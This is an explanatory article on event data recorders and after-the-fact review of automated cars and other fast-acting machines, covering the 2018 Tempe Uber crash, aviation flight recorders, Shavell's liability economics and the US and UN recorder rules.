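# Event data recorders and after-the-fact review of machines that act too fast for prior approval

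## Why some machines cannot wait for approval, and what a record might do instead

An event data recorder (EDR) is a function in a car, usually in the airbag controller, that saves a few seconds of data around a crash. Police, insurers and courts use the data to work out what the car and its driver did. Engineers have built or proposed comparable recorders for automated cars, robots that work among people, and voice agents, which are programs that hold spoken conversations. These machines can brake, move an arm or finish a sentence before a person could consider the action and approve it. One response is to let the machine act and review a record of its actions later. It is an open question how far such a review can serve as oversight and how far it merely documents harm.

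Forms of oversight differ in when they can change an outcome. With prior approval, a person permits a specific action before the machine takes it, and a refusal prevents the action. With live supervision, a person or program watches the machine as it acts and can interrupt it, which may still prevent or reduce the harm. After-the-fact review examines a record once the action is over and can change something that happens later. A licence to operate permits an activity rather than each action within it, so it is not prior approval in this sense. For example, a state that lets a company test cars on its roads does not approve each turn the cars make.

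Prior approval works only if a person has time to read the request, understand it and answer while the action is still useful. Live supervision can work with less time, because a supervisor who is already watching only has to notice and react. Review after the fact has no such deadline, but it can affect only later events.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

On a Sunday night in March 2018, a test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. A safety operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's sensor and camera data.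 The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | No detection yet; speed about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; system classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Classification switches between unknown object and vehicle, then to bicycle; no predicted path crosses the car's | Still looking down |
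| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle fully in the car's path; system registers an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown | Eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | Operator's steering disengages the system; speed 39 mph | Begins to steer left |

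The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

More than four seconds passed between detection and emergency because of how the software predicted movement. Each time it reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions. Without them, it treated her as stationary or, once a classification had held for a moment, as traffic that would stay in the next lane. The software also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

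Nobody could have approved an emergency stop in these conditions, because the system did not detect the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. A car at 43 mph covers about 75 feet in that time. Uber feared that false alarms would make its cars brake violently for no reason, so the software suppressed braking for one second after it detected an emergency. This delay was much like waiting for human permission, since the software checked the hazard while the operator was free to take over, but no sound alerted the operator when the delay began. When it ended, the software still did not brake hard. Its rules allowed hard braking only if that would avoid the collision entirely, and they capped braking at 0.71 g, although police tests showed that the car could reach 0.92 g on that road.

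Live supervision had a better chance of working, because the NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and begin to respond. But this operator was streaming a television show on her phone. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the console, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes.

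The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but it also called that distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the drop in attention that occurs when people monitor a system that seldom fails. Laboratory studies and earlier crashes support this, and the agency, summarising the research, wrote that people are "very poor at this task". Monitoring tends to get worse as automation improves. Uber had made the job harder about five months earlier, when it withdrew the second operator from each car. After-the-fact review should therefore be compared with supervision as companies practise it, which in Tempe meant one person, at night, on a route that she had already completed 73 times in autonomous mode.

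Programs can supervise machines that act too fast for people to supervise. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever its own system drove, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of the woman's path. The factory system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system would probably have done worse, but in a British closed-course test with a dummy and a bicycle, the standard car also either stopped in time or slowed greatly. Being able to review a crash afterward does not justify switching off an automatic check of this kind.

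Uber also had the means to review its operators' conduct after the fact, months before the crash. Cameras in its test cars filmed the operators, and between April 2017 and February 2018 managers used the footage to identify 18 who had broken the company's phone policy. They retrained nine and dismissed nine. Footage allows this kind of review only if somebody examines it and can act on the result, and managers looked infrequently, usually after somebody had reported a possible infraction. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had watched footage of this operator before the crash, though it would have shown any phone use on her earlier shifts.

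### What a record needs in order to change anything

A record can influence later conduct through accountability, through learning or through deterrence, and a recorder alone supplies none of them.

Accountability has the most demanding definition. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about European government, Mark Bovens describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, inspectorate or professional tribunal. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgement. Consequences for the actor must be possible, though they need not follow in every case. By this definition, a company that publishes its crash data has been transparent but not yet accountable, because no particular body has questioned it. Accountability therefore needs a body with powers as well as a record. It also needs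 a person or an organisation as the actor, because a car cannot justify its conduct.

Bovens also describes the "problem of many hands", in which outsiders struggle to tell who contributed what to an organisation's conduct. A recorder can make this worse because it captures some people's contributions and misses others'. The Tempe footage showed where the operator was looking, to within about a second. It contained nothing about the managers who had removed her colleague from the passenger seat, or about why braking was suppressed for one second. Investigators had to get that information from the company. Anyone who judged the case on the recordings alone would have blamed the operator.

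Learning from incidents means using the findings about one failure to prevent the next, so a fix has to reach every machine with the same fault. Uber could apply fixes directly to its own cars. It rewrote its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, to allow for people crossing mid-block and to brake hard even when that would only make a collision less severe. It left Volvo's emergency braking on, put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. In Uber's own simulation, according to the NTSB, the revised software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. This is decent evidence that Uber had repaired this fault, but much weaker evidence about faults that had not yet caused a crash.

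The NTSB's influence beyond Uber was weak because it could only recommend rules for regulators to make. It recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, require every company testing automated cars to submit a safety self-assessment, and that NHTSA evaluate the submissions. By then 16 developers had submitted one voluntarily, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. In a December 2019 letter, the NTSB (2019) asked for a response within 90 days, and NHTSA (2020) replied in March. When the NTSB issued its report, twenty months after the crash, Arizona had still not set up a process for vetting applications to test.

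Deterrence works before any failure, when people behave more carefully because they expect a later penalty. Bovens describes accountability as looking backwards, but allows that actors who anticipate a bad verdict may adjust in advance. The effect depends on the expected penalty, which is roughly the chance of detection multiplied by the severity of the sanction. Uber's policy made phone use at the wheel a dismissal offence, but spot-checks were so rare that the chance of detection was low, and half of the drivers whom managers caught kept their jobs. The proposal to replace prior permission with the threat of liability applies the same logic to companies.

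These aims can conflict. An investigator who wants to learn needs witnesses to talk, but a witness who expects a penalty has a reason to say little. US law deals with this by separating the functions. The NTSB assigns no blame, and courts and prosecutors have to build their own case. No party may use the NTSB's reports as evidence in a civil suit for damages arising from the accident.

### The model from aviation

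The idea that a record can improve safety comes largely from the aircraft flight recorder. Between 1952 and 1954, seven Comets, the first jet airliners, crashed and killed 110 people. Several broke up at high altitude with no survivors or witnesses. David Warren, a fuel chemist at a government laboratory in Melbourne, saw that investigators had too little data and proposed a crashproof recorder. According to the National Museum of Australia, his first professionally built prototype stored four hours of cockpit sound on steel wire, along with eight instrument readings taken four times a second, and erased old material unless the aircraft crashed. Australian officials showed little interest. According to the Defence Science and Technology Group's *Black box flight recorder*, the judge at the inquiry into an unexplained Fokker Friendship crash at Mackay, Queensland, in 1960 ordered recorders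 for all future Australian aircraft. Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, the state where an accident happens must open an investigation. *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, gives prevention as the only objective. An article in *Air and Space Law*, *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety*, argues that this purpose and the investigators' independence give them the opportunity to review crucial evidence. Their findings can then lead to changes across a whole fleet. Under the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), part of the US federal regulations, the aviation regulator issues a legally enforceable rule when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other products of the same design.

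That channel can be very fast and still fail. On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. Boeing and Indonesian investigators read the flight data recorder, which indicated false readings from a sensor that measures the angle of the wing to the airflow. Avionics International (2018) reported an emergency directive for the 737 MAX little more than a week after the crash. The directive changed the flight manual but not the aircraft, so it again relied on live supervision by pilots, who had to recognise the fault and respond as it happened. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, also a 737 MAX, crashed the following March. The NTSB's *Investigation of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302* covers both crashes.

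Several researchers want to extend the aviation model to autonomous machines in general. Stanford HAI's *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021) describes an international team's proposal for recorders in everything from medical devices to robot lawnmowers. The ethical black box for social robots is a similar idea. Gregory Falco, a member of the team, says that failures now produce "a lot of shoulder shrugs". The team wants companies to publish their recorder data so that rivals can learn from it, but it relies on pressure from insurers, courts and customers rather than asking governments to make recorders compulsory. That pressure may be enough to get recorders built, but it does not supply two things aviation has, an independent investigator and someone with the authority to order a fix across every manufacturer's products.

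Even with both in place, review cannot undo the harm that prompted it, whether the review leads to a penalty, a redesign or greater caution. The people on flight 610 were dead before anyone read the recorder, and so was the woman in Tempe. Review protects the people who encounter the machine next, but only if the next failure is similar enough to the last for the remedy to work. Companies can learn with less harm if they also examine ordinary operation and near misses, as Uber could have done with its cabin video. If a machine's first serious failure could kill many people at once, the smaller failures before it are the only ones that people could review in time to prevent those deaths.

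## When the threat of liability can replace permission in advance

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out when liability can control a risk as well as safety regulation does. Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards, while safety regulation sets a standard of care that people or firms must meet before they may carry on an activity. Such a standard can apply to a car that brakes too fast for anyone to approve the braking because, like a licence, it does not require prior approval of each action. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984, identifies four factors that determine the choice between the two. An event data recorder affects some of these factors more than others.

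| Determinant | Favours liability when | Favours regulation when | What a recorder changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The company or driver knows more | The regulator knows more | Depends on who receives the data |
| Ability to pay | Assets cover the harm | Harm exceeds assets | Nothing directly |
| Chance of escaping suit | Victims can trace the harm and prove its cause | Harm is hard to trace or prove | A good deal, in either direction |
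| Administrative cost | Accidents are rare, so there are few cases | Checking in advance costs less than litigation | Makes proof cheaper, but every machine needs a device |

The people closest to a risk usually know most about it. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) gives the example of someone felling a tree in a backyard, where no authority could know the odds of the tree hitting the neighbour's garage. Uber was likewise better placed than Arizona to know that its software did not account for people crossing mid-block. But a regulator that receives crash records from every manufacturer may spot a fault that each company has seen only once. If companies underestimate a risk that the regulator understands, the threat of liability will not make them careful enough.

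Liability has a cost advantage over prior approval because courts start work only after an accident, but each case is expensive. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that the system spends a dollar or more, on average, for every dollar a victim receives. A recorder may shorten the argument over what happened, but manufacturers have to fit one to every machine, including the great majority that never crash.

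### The injurer's calculation

The remaining two determinants, the chance of escaping suit and the ability to pay, enter a formula. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm if an accident happens. Society does best at the x that minimises x + p(x)·h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. The injurer instead minimises

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

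where q is the chance of having to pay and y is the injurer's assets. The last term is the smaller of harm and assets, since nobody can pay more than they own. In the 1983 model Shavell defines q as the probability of suit and assumes that every suit succeeds. Crash victims often know whom to sue but cannot prove what the car did, so for recorders it makes more sense to read q as the chance that a court holds the injurer liable. If q is below 1, or y is below h, the injurer in effect treats the harm as smaller than it is and takes too little care.

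Suppose a $4,000 precaution cuts the chance of a $1 million harm from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Expected harm falls by $5,000, so the precaution is worth its cost to society. Whether it is worth the cost to the injurer depends on q and y.

| Chance of liability (q) | Assets (y) | Expected payment without the precaution | Expected payment with it | Saving | Injurer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
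| 0.5 | $1 million or more | $5,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 | Skips it |
| 0.9 | $1 million or more | $9,000 | $4,500 | $4,500 | Takes it |
| 0.9 | $500,000 | $4,500 | $2,250 | $2,250 | Skips it |

For an injurer with ample assets, the precaution breaks even when the probability of being held liable, q, is 0.8, so a recorder that raises q from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the precaution worth taking. If the injurer has only $500,000 in assets, no recorder can change the decision, because even if liability were certain, the precaution would save the injurer only $2,500, which is less than it costs.

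On the same figures, a company might not want the recorder. Without one, it skips the precaution and expects to pay $5,000. With one, it spends $4,000 on the precaution and still expects to pay $4,500, so it is $3,500 worse off, although society gains $1,000 minus the cost of the device. Companies have other reasons to record, such as defending themselves against unfounded claims. But a policy that relies on a higher q cannot let companies decide whether to keep the evidence, and some European laws now penalise the absence of a record.

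Courts could raise damages instead of q. Shavell notes that if an injurer pays only with probability q, damages of h/q bring expected liability back up to h. If h is $1 million and q is 0.5, the award is $2 million, which works only if the injurer has $2 million. If the injurer has exactly $1 million, doubling the award changes nothing, but a recorder would still help by raising q. Escape and insolvency therefore call for different remedies here, which fits Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's proposal in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* to separate the two, which earlier writers had treated as one problem.

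### Negligence and insurance

The formula describes strict liability, under which injurers pay for any harm they cause. Most accident law instead uses negligence, under which injurers pay only if they took less care than the court requires. If the court requires the $4,000 precaution, an injurer who takes it owes nothing, and so saves the whole expected payment rather than half of it. That saving is $5,000 at q = 0.5 with ample assets, and $4,500 at q = 0.9 with assets of $500,000. Both exceed the precaution's cost, so the injurer now takes it in both cases. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, proves more generally that limited assets still weaken the incentive under negligence, but less than under strict liability.

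However, strict liability requires a court to observe only the harm and its cause, while negligence also requires it to establish how much care the injurer took and how much would have been enough. A recorder helps when care means braking or watching the road, but it records little about the care a company took at the design stage. In the 2008 survey, Shavell gives research and development as an example of conduct that is hard to include in a negligence standard. When a company meets that standard, victims bear the remaining $5,000 of expected harm, so the company has no financial reason to put fewer machines on the road.

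Insurance could in principle make up for limited assets, but the fewer assets people have, the less reason they have to buy it. In the 1986 paper, Shavell considers someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. For this person, 70% of the premium for full coverage would pay for losses they would never otherwise bear. Governments can make insurance compulsory, but according to Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, this tends to make people more careful when insurers can observe their level of care and less careful when insurers cannot.

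A recorder can help with the problem of limited assets by showing an insurer how its customer behaves. A few seconds of crash data are of little use for setting a premium beforehand. An in-vehicle monitoring system, which records everyday driving to give drivers feedback, would work better, as would cabin video like Uber's. Some kinds of care would still be hard for an insurer to observe. Shavell's 1986 example was how well an electric utility trains its nuclear plant operators.

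### Deaths, scattered losses and catastrophes

Courts have sometimes intervened before an accident because damages cannot make up for a death. *Safety and Health Regulation* describes a railroad's objection to "pillar-pulling", the removal of supports from a mine, because the ground might sink under its trains. The court agreed that damages afterwards would be inadequate when lives were at stake. Courts infrequently order a halt to risky activities, though, and the inadequacy of damages is a weaker objection to liability as a deterrent than as compensation. Shavell argues that the justification for liability must lie largely in the incentives it creates, since ordinary insurance compensates victims much more cheaply. The threat of liability can therefore prevent deaths, provided the damages are large enough. If courts set damages for a death too low, injurers will give the harm too little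 weight, even when the event record is perfect.

Liability is harder to enforce when harm is spread thinly over many people. Suppose a voice agent gives 100,000 callers wrong information that costs each of them $20. The total is $2 million, but nobody hires a lawyer over $20, so q is close to zero. A log of every call would prove the harm, but no single suit would be worth bringing. Somebody would have to combine the claims, or a regulator would have to act on the log.

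*Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* treats a very low probability of an accident as a reason to favour liability, because developing and enforcing rules is slow and expensive. That is persuasive for a rare accident of ordinary size, but for a catastrophe the injurer's limited assets matter more. In Shavell's example, a nuclear utility has assets of $100 million and could cause losses in the billions. If the loss were $5 billion, the utility would pay at most 2 per cent of it, and nothing more if the harm were greater. It might then build a plant that it should not build and also spend too little on making the plant safe.

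A record can also lower q by clearing the company. If the driver was at fault, this is an improvement, because the manufacturer stops paying for accidents it could not have prevented. An accurate but incomplete record, like the Tempe video, is more troublesome because it can shift blame from the company to the operator. In the invented case, if such a record cut the manufacturer's q from 0.5 to 0.2, the precaution would save the manufacturer $1,000 instead of $2,500, even if the precaution were a software change that only the manufacturer could make.

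### Penalising conduct as well as harm

Before Shavell, the economist Donald Wittman compared regulation and liability in *Prior Regulation versus Post Liability* (1977) as a choice between monitoring inputs and monitoring outcomes. Police monitor an input when they fine speeding drivers, while a court responds to an outcome when it awards damages after a crash. In his account, much depends on which is cheaper to monitor. Recorders make inputs cheaper to observe, but an EDR does this only for journeys that end in a crash or a similar event, and everyday monitoring covers the rest.

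Penalties on inputs can be small and frequent, which avoids much of the problem of limited assets. Suppose an inspector caught half of the firms that skipped the $4,000 precaution and fined each one $10,000. Skipping it would then cost $5,000 on average, and even a firm that could never pay $1 million would do better to take the precaution. But somebody must know in advance which precaution to require. Uber's rule against phones was easy to write, but a rule that software must keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object would have been much harder to think of before the crash.

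In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell concludes that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally an advantage. In the 1983 version, he finds that liability alone is best only when suit is certain and assets cover the largest possible harm, assuming that injurers know the risk. In a numerical example from that version, the harm injurers would cause ranges from $10,000 to $100,000. The regulator cannot tell them apart, so it must require all of them to spend the same amount on care. Under regulation alone, the best amount to require is $86.12.

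| Assets and chance of suit | Better if used alone | Best standard when liability also applies |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 and 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 and 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first row, the standard affects only injurers who would cause less than about $13,000 of harm, because liability already leads the others to spend more than $70. In the last row, liability is too weak to add anything. Assets and the chance of suit change together, so the example does not isolate the effect of a better record. It does suggest that a record that raises the chance of suit is a reason to relax an advance standard rather than abolish it. The calculation leaves out administrative costs and assumes that firms remain liable after meeting the standard, which Shavell describes as the general legal principle.

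An advance standard can also help firms that cannot predict what a court will count as due care. In the 2008 survey, Shavell credits Craswell and Calfee with emphasising that errors in judging negligence lead injurers to take the wrong amount of care, and under some assumptions too much. Accurate records should reduce mistakes about what an injurer did, but a firm cannot use them to predict what care a court will later require.

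### Whom a penalty can move

All of these calculations apply only if the injurer compares costs. A driver, a safety operator or a manufacturer can do that, but a braking controller cannot if nothing in its software represents a penalty. Uber's controller applied rules that engineers had written. Liability can affect such a machine only if the company expects the penalty while its engineers are still choosing those rules.

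Liability can only partly deter the person at the wheel. As Shavell notes, individuals cannot control their behaviour perfectly at every moment. A penalty may persuade an operator to put away a phone, but it probably does less to prevent automation complacency. The operator also has to know about the recorder to be deterred by it, and trials have tested whether recording changes how drivers behave. Few operators could pay the damages for a death. One remedy is vicarious liability, which makes a party with some control over the injurer, such as an employer, pay as well. An employer can put a second person in the car or install an alarm, as Uber did after the crash.

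Developers could give a machine a numerical penalty for causing harm, and it would choose its actions partly to avoid that penalty. But the developers would set the penalty's size, so their own liability would still matter. A court could not usefully make the machine itself liable for damages, because it owns nothing, and in Shavell's formula an injurer with no assets (y = 0) takes no care.

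## The car's event data recorder: what it keeps and what it misses

Nearly every new car sold in the United States has an event data recorder (EDR), and a typical record takes up only a few kilobytes. The record is good evidence of the car's speed and how its restraints performed, but much weaker evidence of what any driving software did.

### From buffer to download

While the car is running, the airbag control module, the computer that times the airbags, receives the speed, accelerator pedal position and brake status from the car's other computers. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2025), a proposal to amend the US rule, explains that the EDR holds these readings in a temporary buffer. New readings continually replace old ones, and after an ordinary journey the EDR has kept none.

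The data survive only if something triggers the recorder. The US rule is 49 CFR Part 563, and NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2023) gives its text before the latest amendments. That version sets the trigger threshold at a change in speed of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, measured along the length of the car. Cars that record sideways changes in speed must apply the same threshold to those. The recorder must also save its data if the car fires an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset, even below the threshold.

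A change of 8 km/h in 150 milliseconds is an average deceleration of about 1.5 g, which is more than a car's brakes can normally produce. In the police tests in Tempe, the Volvo braked at 0.92 g, enough to slow it by only 4.9 km/h in that time. A driver who brakes as hard as possible and stops just short of a child would therefore normally leave no record, so the EDR is a poor source of data on near misses.

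Once triggered, the EDR writes the buffered data to permanent memory. The crash may have cut off the battery, so capacitors in the module supply the power, and the airbags draw on the same reserve. A longer record takes longer to write and may need more stored energy. A 2007 Ford kept 23.6 seconds of data from before a crash, according to NHTSA's earlier proposal in the Federal Register (2022). But Ford's comments, which appear in NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), explain that the car stored the data in the engine's control module, which had no reserve power and did not meet the federal requirements for surviving a crash. Ford later moved the function to the restraint module, which met them but kept five seconds.

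After the crash, an investigator connects a reading tool and copies the data, leaving the original in place. Manufacturers must ensure a suitable tool is on sale within 90 days of a car's first sale, and most use one made by Bosch. An investigator with the car, the tool and legal access can therefore get these data without the manufacturer's help. The EDR must lock the record of a crash in which an airbag fired. If none did, the manufacturer may let a later event overwrite the record.

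Part 563 lists 15 data elements that every EDR must save. Only speed, accelerator position and brake status are recorded over time in the seconds before the crash. The others include the change in speed during the impact, the driver's seat-belt status and the timing of the front airbags. The rule does not cover audio or video, and the EDR does not record where the crash happened. To show that a driver ran a red light, an investigator has to combine the speed and braking data with information about the road and the signals.

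### A standard for a voluntary device

No US rule requires a car to have an EDR, but under Part 563 any recorder a manufacturer does fit must save a standard set of data in a standard format. NHTSA adopted the rule in 2006, and it took full effect in September 2012. NHTSA estimated that by model year 2021, 99.5 per cent of light vehicles weighing up to 3,855 kg fully loaded had an EDR that complied. The rule also has an unloaded weight limit of 2,495 kg, and one commenter warned that some newer electric vehicles exceed it.

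NHTSA proposed requiring EDRs in light vehicles in 2012, and some members of Congress resisted. The Congressional Research Service's *"Black Boxes" in Passenger Vehicles* (2014) describes an amendment to bar federal spending on enforcing such a mandate, which the House adopted by voice vote in June 2014. NHTSA withdrew its proposal in 2019 because almost all light vehicles had EDRs anyway. Its judgement about how many cars would have recorders was reasonable, but without a mandate manufacturers remained free to switch the function off. Their trade association raised this possibility when NHTSA asked for more data.

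### Why five seconds became twenty

NHTSA first proposed eight seconds of pre-crash data but settled on five in 2006, partly because it feared that a longer record would overload the EDR's processor. In 2015 Congress passed the Fixing America's Surface Transportation (FAST) Act, which required the agency to find out how many seconds of data crash investigators need and to change the rule accordingly.

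NHTSA commissioned *Event Data Recorder Duration Study* (Chen, Tatem and Gabler, 2022) from Virginia Tech. The researchers first examined 1,583 EDR records from crashes between 2000 and 2015 to estimate how often a driver had begun to brake, steer or release the accelerator before the five-second window opened. They then used two studies of everyday driving in instrumented cars to estimate how long the relevant actions last.

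| Crash type | Start of braking missed | Start of steering missed | Accelerator release missed | Cars with steering data | Time that covers 90% of the actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 35% | 80% | 9% | 44 | 12.3 s |
| Intersection | 35% | 64% | 4% | 109 | 16.0–18.6 s |
| Road departure | 35% | 88% | 8% | 50 | 6.0 s |

The steering percentages are the highest in the table but the least reliable. They come from small samples, and Chen and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with more cars. The researchers treated the start of steering as missed whenever the wheel was off centre five seconds before impact, which would include a driver simply following a bend. SAE International, an engineering standards body, pointed out that some older recorders registered steering only beyond 16 degrees, so the study may also have erred in the other direction by overlooking gentler manoeuvres.

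The 35 per cent figure for missed braking comes from far more cars, but it is an upper bound, and the true share is probably lower. About four-fifths of the cars with braking data sampled the brake only once a second. If such a car first recorded braking four seconds before impact, the driver could have started almost a second earlier, so the researchers counted the braking as starting five seconds before impact.

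A 20-second recording would cover 90 per cent of the pre-crash actions in the study, but 12.3 seconds would be enough if intersections were excluded. The intersection times include the whole approach and crossing in normal driving, whether or not the driver made a mistake. NHTSA wrote that five seconds captured less than 1 per cent of "total intersection event time". The typical approach and crossing took 13 to 15 seconds, so the figure makes sense only as the share of crossings that fitted entirely within five seconds.

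The problem looks smaller in the crash data. Chen and colleagues reconstructed the paths of cars in 429 records from intersection crashes and estimated that only about 13 per cent had entered the intersection more than five seconds before impact, so five seconds of data was usually enough to show how fast the car was going when it entered. General Motors, whose newest recorders already kept eight seconds, told NHTSA that eight was more than sufficient. SAE argued that the additional time would almost always show steady driving. NHTSA answered that Congress had asked about the causes of crashes, and that investigators need to see what drivers did earlier to understand those causes.

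### Samples and distances

In December 2024 NHTSA adopted the 20-second window and raised the sampling rate from 2 to 10 readings a second. The number of samples is the rate multiplied by the duration, plus one for the initial reading, so each data element goes from 2 × 5 + 1 = 11 samples to 10 × 20 + 1 = 201. The distances below are for a car travelling at 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h.

| | 5 seconds at 2 Hz | 20 seconds at 10 Hz |
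|---|---|---|
| Samples per data element | 11 | 201 |
| Time between samples | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Distance between samples | 15 m | 3 m |
| Distance covered by the whole record | 150 m | 600 m |
| Data points for all seven affected elements | 77 | 1,407 |

Of the seven elements, every EDR must record speed, accelerator and brake. The rule covers the other four (engine speed, anti-lock braking, stability control and steering) only if the manufacturer chooses to record them. NHTSA estimated the extra memory at 1.33 kilobytes per event.

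At the old rate, a driver could press and release the brake between two samples, and the recorder would miss it. This argument for sampling more often is stronger than the argument for recording longer, which relies on a small set of old cars. Bosch supported the faster rate but thought data about new vehicle technologies would be more useful than a longer record.

Investigators will still have to allow for timing errors, because the car's computers do not all take their readings at the same moment. Under the 2023 text, a reading labelled one second before the crash may come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before it and the crash itself. A car at 30 metres per second covers 33 metres in that interval. NHTSA expects faster sampling to reduce this uncertainty, but concedes that true synchronisation may not be possible.

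### Struck pedestrians and driving software

A car can kill a pedestrian without reaching the trigger threshold, because a person weighs much less than a car. If an 1,800 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a 75 kg pedestrian and carries them along at its own speed, conservation of momentum implies that the impact slows the car by 50 × 75 / 1,875, or 2 km/h. Braking at 0.92 g throughout the same 150 milliseconds would slow it by another 4.9 km/h. The total is still below 8 km/h, so unless a restraint fires, the EDR need not keep anything. The Tempe investigators could work from the test car's own sensor logs and video, but an ordinary car in the same collision might have left no EDR record.

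Several commenters asked NHTSA to close this gap. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, suggested that automatic emergency braking should also trigger the recorder. This would also save data from some near misses in which the braking prevented a crash. NHTSA declined because its proposal had covered only the length and frequency of recording, but it may address the trigger in a later rule.

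When software is driving, even a complete EDR record can be hard to interpret. NHTSA defines the brake reading as whether someone pressed the pedal, and the accelerator reading as the acceleration the driver requested. If software slows the car, the required data may show the speed falling while the brake is "off". Part 563 does not require the EDR to record whether adaptive cruise control, lane keeping or automatic emergency braking was on, or whether any of them intervened. The NTSB told NHTSA that investigators need more than the current data to understand crashes involving driver assistance.

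Some manufacturers record such information voluntarily. NHTSA found model-year 2021 vehicles whose EDRs recorded the status of adaptive cruise control, emergency braking and collision warnings. The longer recording window could discourage this, because the additional samples compete for the same memory. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the manufacturers' trade association, warned that some companies might stop recording driver-assistance data to make room. NHTSA accepted that companies might have to reallocate memory, since Congress had prioritized the length of the record. This could be a bad exchange for the oversight of machines, because fifteen more seconds of pedal positions would be of little help in reviewing a crash where the driver was not using the pedals.

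### UN Regulation 160 and the recorder for automated driving

Under UN Regulation 160, an international standard for EDRs, new types of cars and light vans in Europe have needed a recorder since July 2022, and all new cars and light vans have needed one since July 2024. By NHTSA's count, the regulation requires 23 pre-crash data elements. A later version, in force since July 2024, adds elements for modern safety technologies. But the regulation still requires only five seconds of pre-crash data at 2 Hz, as do the rules in China, Japan and South Korea.

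Europe therefore requires a recorder and more kinds of data, while the United States will require a longer and more finely grained record, but only from manufacturers that choose to install a recorder. The American record will be more useful for determining whether a driver braked too late, though the European approach is more promising for determining what an assistance system was doing.

Both kinds of EDR store a series of measurements around a crash, but neither is designed mainly to establish who was driving. That is the purpose of a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which stores timestamped "flags" showing when the automated system or the human was in control and when control passed between them.

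The times matter as much as the flags. In Tempe, the operator's steering disengaged Uber's system 0.02 seconds before impact. A record of only who was in control at impact would have listed the operator. With the time of the handover, an investigator could see that she had no chance to avoid the crash after taking control. However, a DSSAD could not have shown why the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian, because it records who is in control, not what the system perceives or plans.

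DSSADs also don't cover many of the cars in which software does part of the driving. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) standard for these recorders, IEEE 1616.1, covers driving automation at Levels 3, 4 and 5, where the system does all the driving while it is engaged, although at Level 3 a person must take over when prompted. Most driver assistance on the road today is Level 2 or below, where a person must supervise throughout. A US car with Level 2 assistance may not record the system's status on either device, because Part 563 does not require the EDR to note it and the DSSAD standard does not apply.

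NHTSA is helping to develop a global regulation on automated driving that may include DSSAD requirements. If the United States votes for such a regulation, NHTSA must begin a process to consider adopting it, but need not adopt it.

### The phase-in to 2031

The 2024 amendment gave most manufacturers until September 2027 to comply. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a final rule published in May after three petitions from industry, postponed the start by a year and added a phase-in. The new requirements will apply to 25 per cent of a manufacturer's EDR-equipped vehicles from September 2028, 50 per cent from September 2029, 75 per cent from September 2030 and all of them from September 2031. Small manufacturers have until September 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until September 2033.

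Industry's concerns were mainly hardware and timing. The Motor & Equipment Manufacturers Association, a suppliers' group, said longer records might need larger capacitors, which could require changes to the circuit board, the housing and the space for the module in the car. Suppliers finish the software 18 months before production, and need further periods of 18 months to deliver and test a new system. Fiat Chrysler supported the longer record but said the original date did not fit its product plans.

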